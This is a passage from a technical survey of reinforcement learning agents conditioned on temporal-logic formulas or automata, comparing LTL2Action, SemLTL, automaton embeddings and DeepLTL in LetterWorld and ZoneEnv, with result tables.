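That set belongs to a purely symbolic test with no map, in which the agent must produce a sequence of 15 labels that satisfies a formula. Random formulas are usually too easy, so Kuo and colleagues rejected any that more than 0.0001% of sequences satisfy. After training on 10,000 formulas, the agent satisfied 90% of new ones of similar length, 60% of those about one and a half times as long, and 39% of those about twice as long. An agent that encoded the formula as a single vector with an ordinary recurrent network satisfied 74%, 39% and 23% of the same three groups. When trained on only 1,000 formulas, the first agent satisfied 65%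 of new formulas of similar length.

In a grid world with objects to collect, the agent succeeded 67% of the time on new formulas. But an agent that wasn't given the formula succeeded 48% of the time, so this is weaker evidence that the network had learned what the operators mean. *Compositional RL Agents That Follow Language Commands in Temporal Logic* (Kuo, Barbu and Katz, 2021) later applied the approach to continuous states and actions.

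### LTL2Action: a policy that reads what remains

LTL2Action, the method of Vaezipoor and colleagues, conditions a single policy on the progressed formula. After each move, the program uses the label to progress the formula, simplifies the result with the Spot library, and encodes it as a vector, which the policy receives along with the agent's observations. The episode ends when the formula becomes "true", with a reward of 1, or "false", with a reward of −1. The reward is 0 at every other step.

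The remaining formula serves the same purpose as the automaton state in the product MDP. In the running example, progression with full simplification produces only φ, ψ, "true" and "false", which match q₀, q₁, "done" and "fail". Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy based only on the current state and the remaining formula achieves as much reward as the best policy based on the whole episode so far. Unlike Kuo and colleagues' networks, the policy therefore needs no memory of its own.

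The encoder is a graph neural network that works on the formula's syntax tree. The tree for the running example has nine nodes, one for each operator and each mention of a colour. Every node starts with a code for its symbol. In each round, a node collects the vectors of the nodes directly below it and its own vector, multiplies them by learned weights, and combines them into a new vector:

new x_v = tanh(Σ_r Σ_u W_r x_u / |N_r(v)|).

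Here r ranges over four types of link, N_r(v) is the set of nodes that send information to v along links of type r, and u ranges over that set. The types are a node's link to itself, the link from the single operand of an operator such as "not", and the links from the left and right operands of an operator such as "until". Separate weights for left and right let the network distinguish ¬yellow U green from green U ¬yellow. After eight rounds, the 32-number vector at the top of the tree becomes the embedding of the formula.

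Eight rounds can carry information up at most eight links. Each further step in a reach-avoid formula adds an "and" and an "until", which makes the tree two links deeper. The top vector can therefore include information about every colour in a four-step task, but not about the colours in the fifth step of a longer one. This limit did little harm in the experiments, since progression removes completed steps and brings later ones closer to the top. But the policy cannot always plan for the whole task from the start, even though it receives the whole formula as input.

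### One task with many spellings

Progression produces a correct formula for the remaining task, but not always the shortest one. Suppose the agent in the running example spends several steps in a blue zone, and the program does not simplify the formula. After one blue label the formula is ψ ∨ φ, after two it is ψ ∨ (ψ ∨ φ), and after fifty it has fifty copies of ψ before the φ. These formulas all describe the same task, but the network receives a different tree for each and has to learn that they require the same behaviour.

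Spot removes much of this repetition. Reducing every formula to one standard form would be much harder, because checking whether two LTL formulas are equivalent is PSPACE-complete. Users can also write the same task in different ways. The left and right links have different weights, so F blue ∧ F green and F green ∧ F blue generally produce different vectors unless a program first puts the parts in a standard order. The network can learn from examples that order does not matter, but this is not guaranteed to generalize to formulas unlike those in training.

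### Tasks that never become true or false

LTL2Action gives a reward only when the formula becomes "true" or "false", and some formulas never do. GF green, which requires the agent to keep returning to green, progresses to itself after a green label. After any other label it progresses to F green ∧ GF green, which is equivalent to GF green. FG blue also stays the same after any label. In both cases the agent always receives a reward of 0, however it behaves.

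Even an ordinary task can have this problem if the user writes it carelessly. The agent can never complete the running example if it is written as F(blue ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬yellow, although this formula looks natural. Once the agent has visited blue and green, the formula progresses to G ¬yellow, which can become false but never true. The "until" version works because it forbids yellow only until the agent reaches green. LTL2Action is suited to formulas like this one, called co-safe, for which every satisfying sequence of labels has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction whatever follows.

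Vaezipoor and colleagues mention the possibility of giving a reward after a large number of steps, such as a million. With ZoneEnv's discount factor of 0.998, a reward that far away is worth about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ at the start of the episode, so it would have no effect on training without a different way of discounting.

### Pretraining without physics

"Until" means the same thing in a grid as on a robot, so an encoder can learn it before training on either. For this pretraining, Vaezipoor and colleagues built LTLBootcamp, an environment with only one state. The agent's actions are the propositions, and choosing one makes it true for that step and all the others false. The aim is to satisfy the formula in as few steps as possible. For the running example, the best choices are blue and then green.

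After pretraining the encoder in LTLBootcamp, LTL2Action moves it to the real environment and continues training it there with a new policy. The policy network in LTLBootcamp has only one layer, so most of the learning has to happen in the encoder. Pretraining sped up learning in both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. It had little effect on the final results in LetterWorld, where the largest gain in average reward was from 0.57 to 0.64.

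The agent cannot learn about distance in LTLBootcamp, because every proposition is always one action away. LTLBootcamp also uses the same distribution of formulas as the later training, so Vaezipoor and colleagues did not show that one pretrained encoder would work for arbitrary formulas. They list a general encoder as future work.

### What LTL2Action could do in 2021

The experiments used two families of tasks. In partially ordered tasks, the agent must complete up to four lists of up to five items each, keeping the order within each list but mixing the lists freely. LetterWorld has more than 5 × 10³⁹ such tasks. There are more than 970 million avoidance tasks, each consisting of one or two reach-avoid sequences of up to three steps.

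Vaezipoor and colleagues compared the graph network with a GRU that reads the progressed formula as a list of symbols. They also tested a GRU that reads the original formula without progression, a baseline inspired by Kuo and colleagues. The "myopic" agent is told only whether each letter would advance the task, have no effect or ruin it, and never sees the formula. The table shows the average reward in LetterWorld, which is the success rate minus the violation rate. "Longer" means up to 15 items per list for partially ordered tasks and six steps for avoidance tasks. "More" means 12 lists for partially ordered tasks and three sequences for avoidance tasks.

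| Method | Avoidance: as trained | Longer | More | Partial order: as trained | Longer | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Graph network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GRU with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| GRU without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

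Progression made the biggest difference. Without it, the GRU violated the harder avoidance tasks more often than it completed them. The graph network outperformed the GRU mainly on longer sequences, where the GRU's reward fell sharply. But the GRU trained two to three times faster in wall-clock time.

Partially ordered tasks are easier than their enormous number makes them sound. The agent can fail one only by running out of time, and the myopic agent completed nearly all of them. Reading the whole formula helped the agent finish sooner. On tasks like those in training, the pretrained graph network had a discounted return of 0.48, compared with 0.40 for the myopic agent. With LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94, these returns correspond to finishing in about 12 and 15 steps.

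The ZoneEnv experiment tested control more than generalisation. Each task was a single sequence of one or two steps, and no colour could appear twice in a formula. With four colours, this allows 4 × 3 = 12 one-step tasks and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 two-step tasks, so the agent could practise all 36 many times. The running example is not among them because it mentions yellow twice. LTL2Action solved almost all the tasks, while the myopic agent and the GRU without progression often ran out of time. In later comparisons, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, LTL2Action scored much lower, even on partially ordered tasks in LetterWorld.

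Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested the agent on letters absent from training. They represented each letter by the same random vector of three numbers in the formula and on the grid, so the agent could match the two. On two-step avoidance tasks, the average reward was 0.67 when half the letters were new and 0.61 when all were, compared with −0.37 for random actions. They did not report results for this encoding with only familiar letters, so it is unclear how much the new letters reduced performance.

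*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing formula encoders for being suited either to generalising across many tasks or to learning a single task, but not both.

### Automaton states that carry formulas

SemLTL, the system in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, extends progression to endless tasks. It uses an LDBA in which each state is labelled with a description of what remains to be done. Older translation programs only number the states, and these numbers do not help a policy with an unfamiliar task.

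Each state's description contains up to two formulas. The main formula starts as the whole task and changes by progression, as in LTL2Action. The breakpoint formula tracks the current round of a task that the agent must repeat forever. For GF green, the main formula never changes, and the breakpoint formula starts as F green. When the agent reaches green, the breakpoint formula becomes true, the automaton enters an accepting state, and the breakpoint formula resets to F green for the next round. The agent can therefore receive a reward for every visit.

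A simple example of a task with a jump is F r ∧ FG y. The robot must visit red at some point and eventually stay in yellow forever. The automaton starts in q₀, which is labelled with the whole formula. Visiting red moves it to q₁, where FG y remains. The rest works like the automaton for FG blue, with a jump from q₁ to q₂, where the formula is G y.

SemLTL builds this automaton while the agent acts. At the start only q₀ exists, and the program computes q₁ when the robot reaches red. It can do this because progression gives the next state's formula directly from the current formula and the label.

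### Turning the formulas into numbers

LTL2Action's encoder has to learn from rewards what formulas mean, whereas SemLTL calculates most of its embedding with fixed rules. The main rule uses trueness, a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. To calculate it, SemLTL replaces each outermost temporal subformula with a Boolean variable and finds the fraction of assignments that make the result true. F r ∧ FG y becomes x₁ ∧ x₂, which is true for one assignment in four, so its trueness is 0.25. FG y alone becomes a single variable, so its trueness is 0.5.

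The embedding includes the change in trueness that each possible label would cause. The table gives these changes for the example, treating G y ∨ FG y as the equivalent FG y and assuming that zones do not overlap.

| State | Remaining formula | Trueness | Change on red | Change on yellow | Change on blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | F r ∧ FG y | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| q₁ | FG y | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
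| q₂ | G y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The numbers show that red would make progress in q₀ and that leaving yellow would be disastrous in q₂. These features are a graded version of what the myopic agent received in Vaezipoor and colleagues' experiments. They have the same weakness, because the row for q₀ doesn't show that the robot will need yellow after red.

SemLTL therefore adds a feature for each pair of propositions that estimates how much the second will matter after the first. To calculate it for red and yellow, the program progresses the formula through red, which leaves FG y. It then lists the labels that would satisfy FG y if repeated forever. The only one is {yellow}, so the feature is 1 for yellow after red and 0 for red after red. The policy can use these numbers to choose a red zone close to a yellow one.

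In one experiment testing the pair features, the agent had to collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Two rooms each contained a parcel but only one of the tools, and the agent could not leave a room once it had entered. Without the pair features, the agent succeeded half the time, as it would by choosing a room at random. With them, it quickly learned to choose the correct room.

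The features are only approximations. F r ∧ G ¬r requires the agent to visit red and never visit red, yet its trueness is 0.25, the same as for a task that can be completed. The pair feature does not distinguish F from G, so it is the same for "visit yellow once" and "stay in yellow forever", although the changes in trueness can differ between the two.

Trueness also depends on how a formula is written. In the running example, φ and ψ are single "until" formulas, each with a trueness of 0.5. If the program simplifies the formula after blue to ψ, the trueness stays at 0.5 and blue does not count as progress. If it keeps the longer ψ ∨ φ, the trueness rises to 0.75 and blue does count. The redundancy is therefore useful here, although it hinders LTL2Action's encoder.

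### Choosing among jumps

The policy must also decide whether to move the robot or jump to another automaton state, and a formula may offer several jumps. The number of jumps varies from task to task, so a network with a fixed list of outputs would not work. SemLTL instead computes a vector z_u for the current state and for each state it could jump to, using the same network for all of them. One output layer, or "head", gives each vector a score λ(z_u), and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

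P(u) = exp(λ(z_u)) / Σ exp(λ(z_v)),

where the sum runs over the current state and all the available jumps. If the program selects the current state, a second head chooses an ordinary action. For example, if staying in q₁ has a score of 2 and jumping to q₂ has a score of 0, the robot takes an ordinary action with probability 0.88 and jumps with probability 0.12.

To help the policy compare jumps, the embedding also includes simple measures of complexity, such as the height of the formula's syntax tree and the number of parts joined by "and" or "or". A jump to GF a is usually better than one to GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c, which has more requirements. These measures don't account for the environment, where a might be unreachable, so the policy has to learn from experience what it can achieve. DeepLTL chooses the jump through its path search, and its policy decides only when to make it.

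### How fast automata grow

Constructing the whole automaton in advance can be impractical even for a short formula. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations whose worst-case sizes are asymptotically optimal, so the doubly exponential worst case for LDBAs is unavoidable. Nondeterministic Büchi automata are only singly exponential in the worst case. For n = 5, 2ⁿ is 32 and 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4.3 billion.

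Progression gives an idea of where the second exponential comes from. Every progressed formula combines parts of the original with "and", "or" and "not". Each part can be true or false, so n parts give 2ⁿ cases. A combination can be true or false in each case, so there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) different combinations, and each could need its own state.

Practical tasks are usually far from this limit but can still need many states. A task to visit ten places in any order needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of places still to visit. In a single episode, the agent passes through at most 11 of them, because each change of state removes at least one place from the set. A program that builds states only when the agent reaches them does not have to build the rest.

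The savings were similar in SemLTL's experiments. The table shows success rates on tasks that end, along with the average number of states in the full automaton and the number SemLTL built. This version of ZoneEnv had eight colours. "Timeout" means the method did not produce its first action within ten minutes.

| Tasks | Full automaton | Built by SemLTL | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
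| LetterWorld: small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 4.1 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| LetterWorld: one of three 3-step reach-avoid sequences | 233 | 5.4 | 57% | timeout | 99% |
| LetterWorld: one of six 4-step sequences, one letter always forbidden | 1,072 | 6.8 | 12% | timeout | 91% |
| LetterWorld: a goal with eight "if this, then later that" rules | 300 | 2.8 | 74% | timeout | 100% |
| ZoneEnv: small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 3.4 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
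| ZoneEnv: one of three 3-step reach-avoid sequences | 83 | 5.1 | 66% | 98% | 93% |
| ZoneEnv: one of eight 4-step sequences, one colour always forbidden | 1,162 | 6.7 | 39% | timeout | 79% |
| ZoneEnv: a goal with eight "if this, then later that" rules | 107 | 3.0 | 74% | timeout | 98% |

DeepLTL did as well as SemLTL, or slightly better, whenever it could list the paths. SemLTL avoids building the full automaton and searching it for paths, the steps that cause DeepLTL's timeouts, and it built less than 1% of the automaton in three of the eight groups.

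LTL2Action does not build the automaton either, so its low scores have a different cause. On these tasks both methods track a single progressed formula and differ mainly in how they encode it. SemLTL applies every label to the formula and passes the results to the policy, whereas LTL2Action's graph network has to learn to predict those results. The graph network's range may also be too short, since a formula that joins six 4-step sequences has a tree more than eight links deep. However, the two methods were also trained differently. In LetterWorld, LTL2Action trained only on single reach-avoid sequences of up to three steps, while SemLTL followed a curriculum with a wider mix of formulas.

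SemLTL also did better than DeepLTL on endless tasks. In one group, the robot had to keep triggering a rule and responding to it, with five rules in all. The automata had only 38 states on average, but DeepLTL still timed out, while SemLTL visited an accepting state between three and four times per episode in both environments. On ZoneEnv tasks whose final requirement was to stay in one colour forever, SemLTL averaged 2,503 accepting steps in episodes of 5,000, compared with 914 for DeepLTL. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 497 and 862 respectively.

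Although SemLTL builds states on demand, its embedding still includes values for every label that can occur and for every pair of propositions. In LetterWorld, where each square has at most one letter, this comes to 762 numbers. If many propositions could be true at once, the number of labels could double with each new proposition. The embedding also reserves fixed positions for known propositions, so the policy would need more training before it could use a new one.

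Both LTL2Action and SemLTL need the task as an LTL formula, which is a problem if a user has drawn it as an automaton. Some automata, such as the one for an even number of toggles, have no equivalent formula. For deterministic automata that do have one, the translation in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) produces a formula whose length is at most triply exponential in the size of the automaton. The four-state automaton in the running example has a short formula, but a large automaton could produce one too long for any encoder to process.

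## Conditioning on the automaton: pretrained graph embeddings

A policy can also take the automaton itself as its goal. A network converts the automaton into an embedding, which the policy receives along with its observations. The user then needs neither an LTL formula nor a path. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2023) built an early version in *Automata Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Experience Replay*. One intended use was inferring a task from an expert's demonstrations, which requires predicting how a competent agent would behave under hundreds of candidate DFAs. Training a new policy for each would take far too long.

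### Relabelling failed episodes

The agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid with randomly coloured squares. It received a reward only if its DFA accepted within 20 moves, so an untrained agent almost never earned one on a long task.

For ordinary target states, hindsight experience replay reduces this problem. If an agent sets out for A but ends up at B, the episode is still a good example of how to reach B, so the program stores it again with B as the goal and a reward at the end. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that this works because the goal does not affect how the environment responds to actions. The usual method also needs a rule that maps each state to the one goal it achieves.

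No such rule exists for automata, because a single walk satisfies infinitely many of them. For example, a walk through blue, magenta and then green satisfies "blue, then green", "magenta, then green" and "green, with no yellow before it". Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each of two families of tasks. To relabel an episode with a task of n steps, the program picks n colours that the agent reached and builds the DFA that requires them in order. For reach-avoid tasks, it also adds random prohibitions to each state. This method creates a new automaton, whereas the method of Voloshin and colleagues changes only the starting state of the existing one.

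The walk above fails again if the program gives it a new label with a prohibition that it violates, as in "blue, then green without touching magenta". The published rule only stops the program from forbidding the colour that a step must reach, so some relabelled episodes may still have been failures.

Relabelled episodes made up about 10% of each training batch. With them, the agent learned to visit seven colours in order within a couple of million steps. Without them, it made no progress on sequences of more than four colours, or of more than three when each step also had two colours to avoid.

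It is less clear how to relabel an episode with an arbitrary DFA, since nothing indicates which of the infinitely many candidates would be useful. Relabelling also needs an algorithm that can learn from actions taken in pursuit of a different goal. Deep Q-learning, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues used at first, can do this, but proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Jackermeier and Abate used to train DeepLTL, relies on fresh data from the current policy. In 2024, Yalcinkaya and colleagues switched to PPO and pretrained the encoder, instead of relabelling, to deal with sparse rewards. They write that pretraining needs about as much data as relabelling and covers a larger class of automata, but they give no figures for the comparison.

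### Several small automata instead of one large one

Many tasks are lists of requirements that must all hold. A user might want the running example, "blue, then green, never yellow on the way", and also a visit to magenta at any time. A single DFA for both has to record progress on each, so its states are pairs, with one state from each requirement's own DFA. Its size is the product of the sizes of the DFAs it combines.

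Yalcinkaya and colleagues keep the automata separate to avoid multiplying their states. Their compositional DFA (cDFA) is a set of DFAs, all of which the agent must satisfy. Five DFAs with ten states each contain 50 states in total, while their product can have 10⁵ = 100,000. If each DFA has one failure state, merging every product state that includes a failure into one still leaves up to 9⁵ + 1 = 59,050 states. The task of visiting ten places in any order, which needs 1,024 states as one automaton, becomes ten automata with two states each.

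The saving applies only to requirements joined by "and". The 2024 paper leaves out "or" and "not", which it describes as straightforward extensions. A single DFA can express both, but the user has to build it, and the standard construction for "or" multiplies the numbers of states in the same way.

### From a diagram to a graph

A neural network cannot read an automaton's transition table directly, because the size of the table varies from task to task and the numbering of the states is arbitrary. The program instead turns the cDFA into a graph:

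1. It creates a node for every state. The node's features record whether the state is initial, accepting or rejecting.
2. It creates a node for every transition between two different states and links it to both. The features of this node have one position for each symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for every symbol that triggers the transition.
3. It reverses all the links, so that information flows from the end of the task back to its beginning, and adds a link from each node to itself.
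4. It adds a node labelled "AND" and links the initial state of every DFA to it.

The running example has four states and four transitions between different states: blue from q₀ to q₁, green from q₁ to "done", and yellow from each of q₀ and q₁ to "fail". Each state and each of these transitions has a node, and the "AND" node brings the total to nine. If either blue or magenta could lead from q₀ to q₁, the graph would still have nine nodes, because both symbols would share a transition node. The 2023 version created a separate node for every combination of propositions that could trigger a transition.

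The graph contains no state numbers. The order in which the user lists the DFAs does not matter, whereas the output of LTL2Action's encoder depends on the order of a formula's parts.

### Passing messages to the "AND" node

The network that reads the graph is a graph attention network called GATv2. In each round, every node v replaces its vector h_v with a weighted combination of the vectors of the nodes that link to it, itself included:

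h′_v = Σ α_vu W_tgt h_u,

where the sum runs over those nodes u. The weights α_vu come from scores

e_vu = a · LeakyReLU(W_src h_v + W_tgt h_u),

where W_src and W_tgt are learned matrices, a is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. A softmax turns the scores at each node into positive weights that add up to 1. Three nodes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, receive weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. LTL2Action's graph network weighs all nodes that use the same type of link equally. GATv2 can give an urgent requirement more weight than a distant one, because the weights depend on what the nodes contain.

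After eight rounds, the 32 numbers at the "AND" node are the task's embedding. As in LTL2Action, the eight rounds limit the encoder's range to eight links. The path from the "AND" node back into a DFA has one link to the initial state and then two for each step of the task, so the embedding can include the colours of the first four steps, but the accepting state only if it is at most three steps away. If a task offers two routes that begin with the same four colours and then differ in length, the initial embedding cannot show which is shorter. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reuses the method for teams, removes this limit by treating transitions as links and running n rounds for an automaton with n states.

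Messages also flow in only one direction, from each DFA to the "AND" node, so the DFAs are encoded independently of each other. The encoder therefore has to represent any interaction between requirements at the "AND" node, using vectors that each describe one requirement. For example, if one DFA requires blue before any green and another requires green before any magenta, the agent must visit blue first, even though green would be a good next step for the second DFA alone.

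### Updating the automaton

After every observation, the program moves each DFA along the matching transition, makes the resulting state the new initial state, and minimises the DFA. Minimising removes states the agent can no longer reach and merges states that lead to the same outcomes. In the running example, observing blue makes q₁ the initial state, and minimising removes q₀. The graph shrinks from nine nodes to six, and the policy receives the embedding of "green, avoiding yellow".

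This is the automaton version of progression, and it avoids the difficulty of reducing formulas to a standard form. A fast algorithm reduces any DFA to its smallest equivalent, which is unique apart from state names. But the program minimises each DFA separately, so one task can still have several cDFAs. For example, two automata for "visit blue" and "visit green" together describe the same task as a single automaton for visiting both, but the graphs differ.

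In *Tensorized Automata*, Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026) measured how much updating the embedding matters. Their agent moved around a room, saw only a 5 × 5 area and had no memory. It completed 70.9% of attempts at 17 unfamiliar tasks when the embedding was updated after each event, and 51.6% when the embedding stayed fixed on the original task. An agent without any description of the task completed 51.0%. The uncertainty is close to 20 percentage points either way, but the result is what one would expect from the product MDP.

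### Pretraining in an environment with one state

An agent that learns the encoder and the policy together cannot at first interpret its goal or control its movements, and it rarely receives a reward that would help it learn either. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore train the encoder first, in an automaton version of LTLBootcamp, where the agent chooses one symbol after another. Choosing "blue" feeds blue to every DFA in the set. The reward is 1 when all of them have accepted and −1 as soon as one reaches a rejecting state it cannot leave.

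As in LTLBootcamp, only one linear layer separates the embedding from the choice of symbol, so the encoder has to produce a vector from which a weighted sum can pick out a good next symbol. A second linear layer estimates the expected reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward depends on how many symbols the task still needs, so the embedding should also roughly encode this number.

Pretraining does not force the encoder to record which later steps a task contains. In the one-state environment, "blue, then green" and "blue, then magenta" have the same best first action and take the same number of moves. An encoder could therefore give both tasks the same vector without losing any reward, and a policy that received this vector could not choose the blue zone closest to green. The embedding probably keeps some information about the second colour, because the same network has to select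 green once the agent has been to blue. The test with two orange squares does not show how much it keeps, since a policy can learn the best route for one task even if the embedding does not distinguish that task from others. In 2025, Yalcinkaya and colleagues introduced a different way of training the encoder to guarantee that different tasks receive different embeddings.

### Choosing automata to practise on

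The encoder also needs DFAs to train on. There are infinitely many, so no distribution can give them all the same probability. Even with a limit of five states, a uniform choice would almost always produce an automaton with five, because the number of possible transition tables grows so quickly with size. With four symbols, an automaton with n states has n⁴ⁿ possible tables, which is about 4 billion for four states and 95 trillion for five.

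Filling in the tables at random would also produce poor practice tasks. In about 80% of random automata with ten states, four symbols and one accepting state, one or two well-chosen symbols are enough to reach acceptance. Tasks that require a long sequence of steps, which users often want, would hardly ever appear.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues instead start from reach-avoid sequences. Every path through a DFA is such a sequence, so an encoder that can handle them all has the basic ability it needs for any automaton. Their sampler first generates a sequence by drawing one symbol to reach and one to avoid for each step. Each remaining symbol has no effect with probability 0.9, and otherwise becomes another symbol to reach or to avoid with equal probability. With LetterWorld's twelve letters, this adds one letter per step on average.

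A real automaton also has branches, loops and shortcuts, where several paths interact. The sampler creates these through mutations. Each mutation picks a state and a symbol at random, redirects the corresponding transition to a random destination, removes any transitions out of the accepting state, and minimises the result. The sampler discards a mutation that leaves only a trivial automaton. Applying several mutations produces a reach-avoid derived (RAD) DFA.

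A single mutation can change what a task requires. Suppose the sampler takes the running example and adds a transition on blue from "fail" to q₁. Failure is no longer permanent, because an agent in "fail" can continue by visiting blue, just as it can from q₀. Minimisation therefore merges the two states. In the new task, an agent that touches yellow on the way to green must visit blue again. If a second mutation adds a transition on green from q₀ to "done", the visit to blue is no longer needed, and minimisation reduces the automaton to "reach green".

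The number of DFAs in each practice cDFA follows a geometric distribution with a maximum of five. About half the practice tasks contain one DFA and about 3% contain five. Short sequences are also more common than long ones, and no DFA has more than ten states. The distribution is biased towards automata made of reach-avoid steps.

### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

The 2024 experiments compared three ways of using the encoder in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. The first kept the pretrained encoder's weights frozen, the second continued to train them along with the policy, and the third started with an untrained encoder and trained both it and the policy in the environment.

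Without pretraining, the agents barely learned the tasks. With the frozen encoder, the LetterWorld policy satisfied more than 95% of random RAD tasks, in about five moves on average. Five moves on a 7 × 7 grid are seldom enough to visit more than two or three particular letters, so most of these tasks are short and the 95% mostly measures performance on short tasks.

Training the encoder further instead of freezing it gave slightly worse results with GATv2 and much worse results with a relational graph network like LTL2Action's. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest that the older network has to forget some of the pretraining tasks to specialise, whereas GATv2 learns more robust embeddings. Freezing may also help because most failures early in training come from poor control, and a trainable encoder changes in response to them even if it has encoded the task correctly. *Grounding LTL Tasks in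 Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) also found freezing best, for an encoder of LTL formulas pretrained in LTLBootcamp. The agent in that work also had to learn to recognise the propositions, and a fixed encoder made this more stable.

A frozen encoder also reduces training time, by about 20% according to the main text of the 2024 paper. But the approximate times in its appendix work out to savings of 9% in LetterWorld (50 hours instead of 55) and 42% in ZoneEnv (70 instead of 120). Pretraining took another 14 hours, so in LetterWorld it saves time overall only if several policies use the same encoder.

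### What transfers with the encoder

Success on unfamiliar tasks by the pretrained encoder does not imply success by the policy that uses it, or the reverse. Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested the encoder on its own in the one-state environment, where there is nothing to control, so every failure comes from misinterpreting the automaton.

GATv2 completed around 90% or more of the tasks in every family and nearly 100% in most. The families included sets of up to ten one-step reach-avoid DFAs, twice as many as in pretraining. These sets are hard because each DFA requires the agent to reach one symbol before it touches another, so the agent must visit the symbols in an order that satisfies every DFA. The relational graph network completed about 80% of these sets. It also completed about 80% of the sets of up to five sequences with up to five steps each, compared with nearly 90% for GATv2.

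The embeddings of related tasks were also close together. Replacing two DFAs in a set with their product changed the vector only a little, which suggests that the embedding largely reflects the task rather than how it is described. Tasks that require an even number of visits were near tasks that allow the agent to recover from a mistake, which have a similar structure. The relational network poorly separated recoverable mistakes from fatal ones. These results come from comparing distances and two-dimensional plots, so they do not show whether a policy can get the information it needs from a vector.

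### What transfers with the policy

Tests in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv also evaluate the policy. A LetterWorld policy trained on RAD tasks did almost as well when the limits on task size were removed. Its success rate fell most on long reach-avoid sequences, but stayed above 90% even with up to ten symbols. The accepting state of such a task is beyond the range of the eight rounds of message passing, but this evidently did as little harm here as in LTL2Action.

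Another policy trained only on sets of one to five one-step tasks, yet it satisfied about 90% of RAD tasks. This is possible because the program replaces the automaton after the agent completes each stage, and the policy receives an embedding that indicates the next symbol to reach. The policy can then complete a long task by repeating what it learned on short ones. The transfer is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the policy plans ahead, because a policy that always went to the nearest useful symbol could also score well. The policy trained on the full RAD distribution finished its episodes in fewer moves.

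Results were weaker in ZoneEnv. The policy could handle up to ten DFAs at once if each was short, but it did badly on sequences of five or more steps. Its episodes also became longer, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues suspect that the robot often ran out of time. The encoder could handle long sequences in the one-state environment, so the difficulty of controlling the robot is a plausible cause of the poor results.

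Balakrishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of task length in LetterWorld. They used the released encoder, which probably comes from the 2025 training method, and trained their own policies for 20 million steps. The overall success rate on 28 test tasks was 87.2%. It was 95% on tasks that needed two events, 74% with four or five, and 71% with six or more, though only three tasks were that long. All the test tasks required at least two events, which helps explain why the average is below the 95% from the 2024 paper.

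In their other environment, the room with a limited view, the policy still needed varied training even with a good encoder. Training on 87 tasks instead of 25, with the same frozen encoder and the same number of steps, raised the share of test episodes completed from 60.6% to 70.9%.

### Comparison with formula embeddings

Yalcinkaya and colleagues compared their automaton-conditioned LetterWorld policy with LTL2Action on the partially ordered and avoidance tasks that Vaezipoor and colleagues had designed. Each LTL2Action policy trained on one of these two task families, while the automaton-conditioned policy trained only on RAD tasks. The automaton-conditioned policy matched the LTL2Action policy trained on partially ordered tasks, where both succeeded every time, and beat the one trained on avoidance tasks. It also did well on harder versions of both task families.

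This comparison understates how well LTL2Action can perform. Its encoder, a relational network, had been pretrained on a mixture of both families, which helped little unless the encoder's weights were frozen. When Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrained on avoidance tasks alone, LTL2Action succeeded in at least 97% of episodes on those tasks. The two methods also used different graph networks. The comparison is therefore better evidence that RAD training covers many kinds of task than that automata are a better input than formulas.

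Later tests also favored automaton embeddings. On three LetterWorld tasks, Guo and colleagues measured success rates of 96%, 90% and 86% for automaton embeddings, compared with 51%, 66% and 75% for LTL2Action. The embeddings led to fewer violations on the two tasks where either method had any.

### Comparison with DeepLTL

DeepLTL gives the policy one path through the automaton, while the embedding covers all the paths. Jackermeier and Abate compared the two in ZoneEnv, using frozen GATv2 embeddings. They trained both policies for 15 million steps and averaged the results over five training runs. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful episodes.

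| Task | States | Automaton embeddings | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, then yellow without touching blue in between; also magenta | 6 | 94% / 470 | 92% / 303 |
| Blue or magenta, then yellow, avoiding green throughout | 4 | 87% / 337 | 91% / 187 |
| Random reach-avoid tasks | 4 or 5 | 91% / 401 | 93% / 262 |
| Parity: blue after an even number of visits to green, and yellow after an even number of visits to magenta | 5 | 98% / 292 | 96% / 211 |
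| Yellow, magenta and blue in order, with extra duties after an early visit to green | 15 | 65% / 551 | 92% / 315 |
| Blue, then magenta and green, with no yellow before green; an early visit to green adds three more colours | 19 | 66% / 490 | 94% / 322 |

On the small automata, the success rates were about equal, but DeepLTL needed 28% to 44% fewer steps. The parity task has no LTL formula, so it also shows that DeepLTL can work from an automaton that was not built from an LTL formula.

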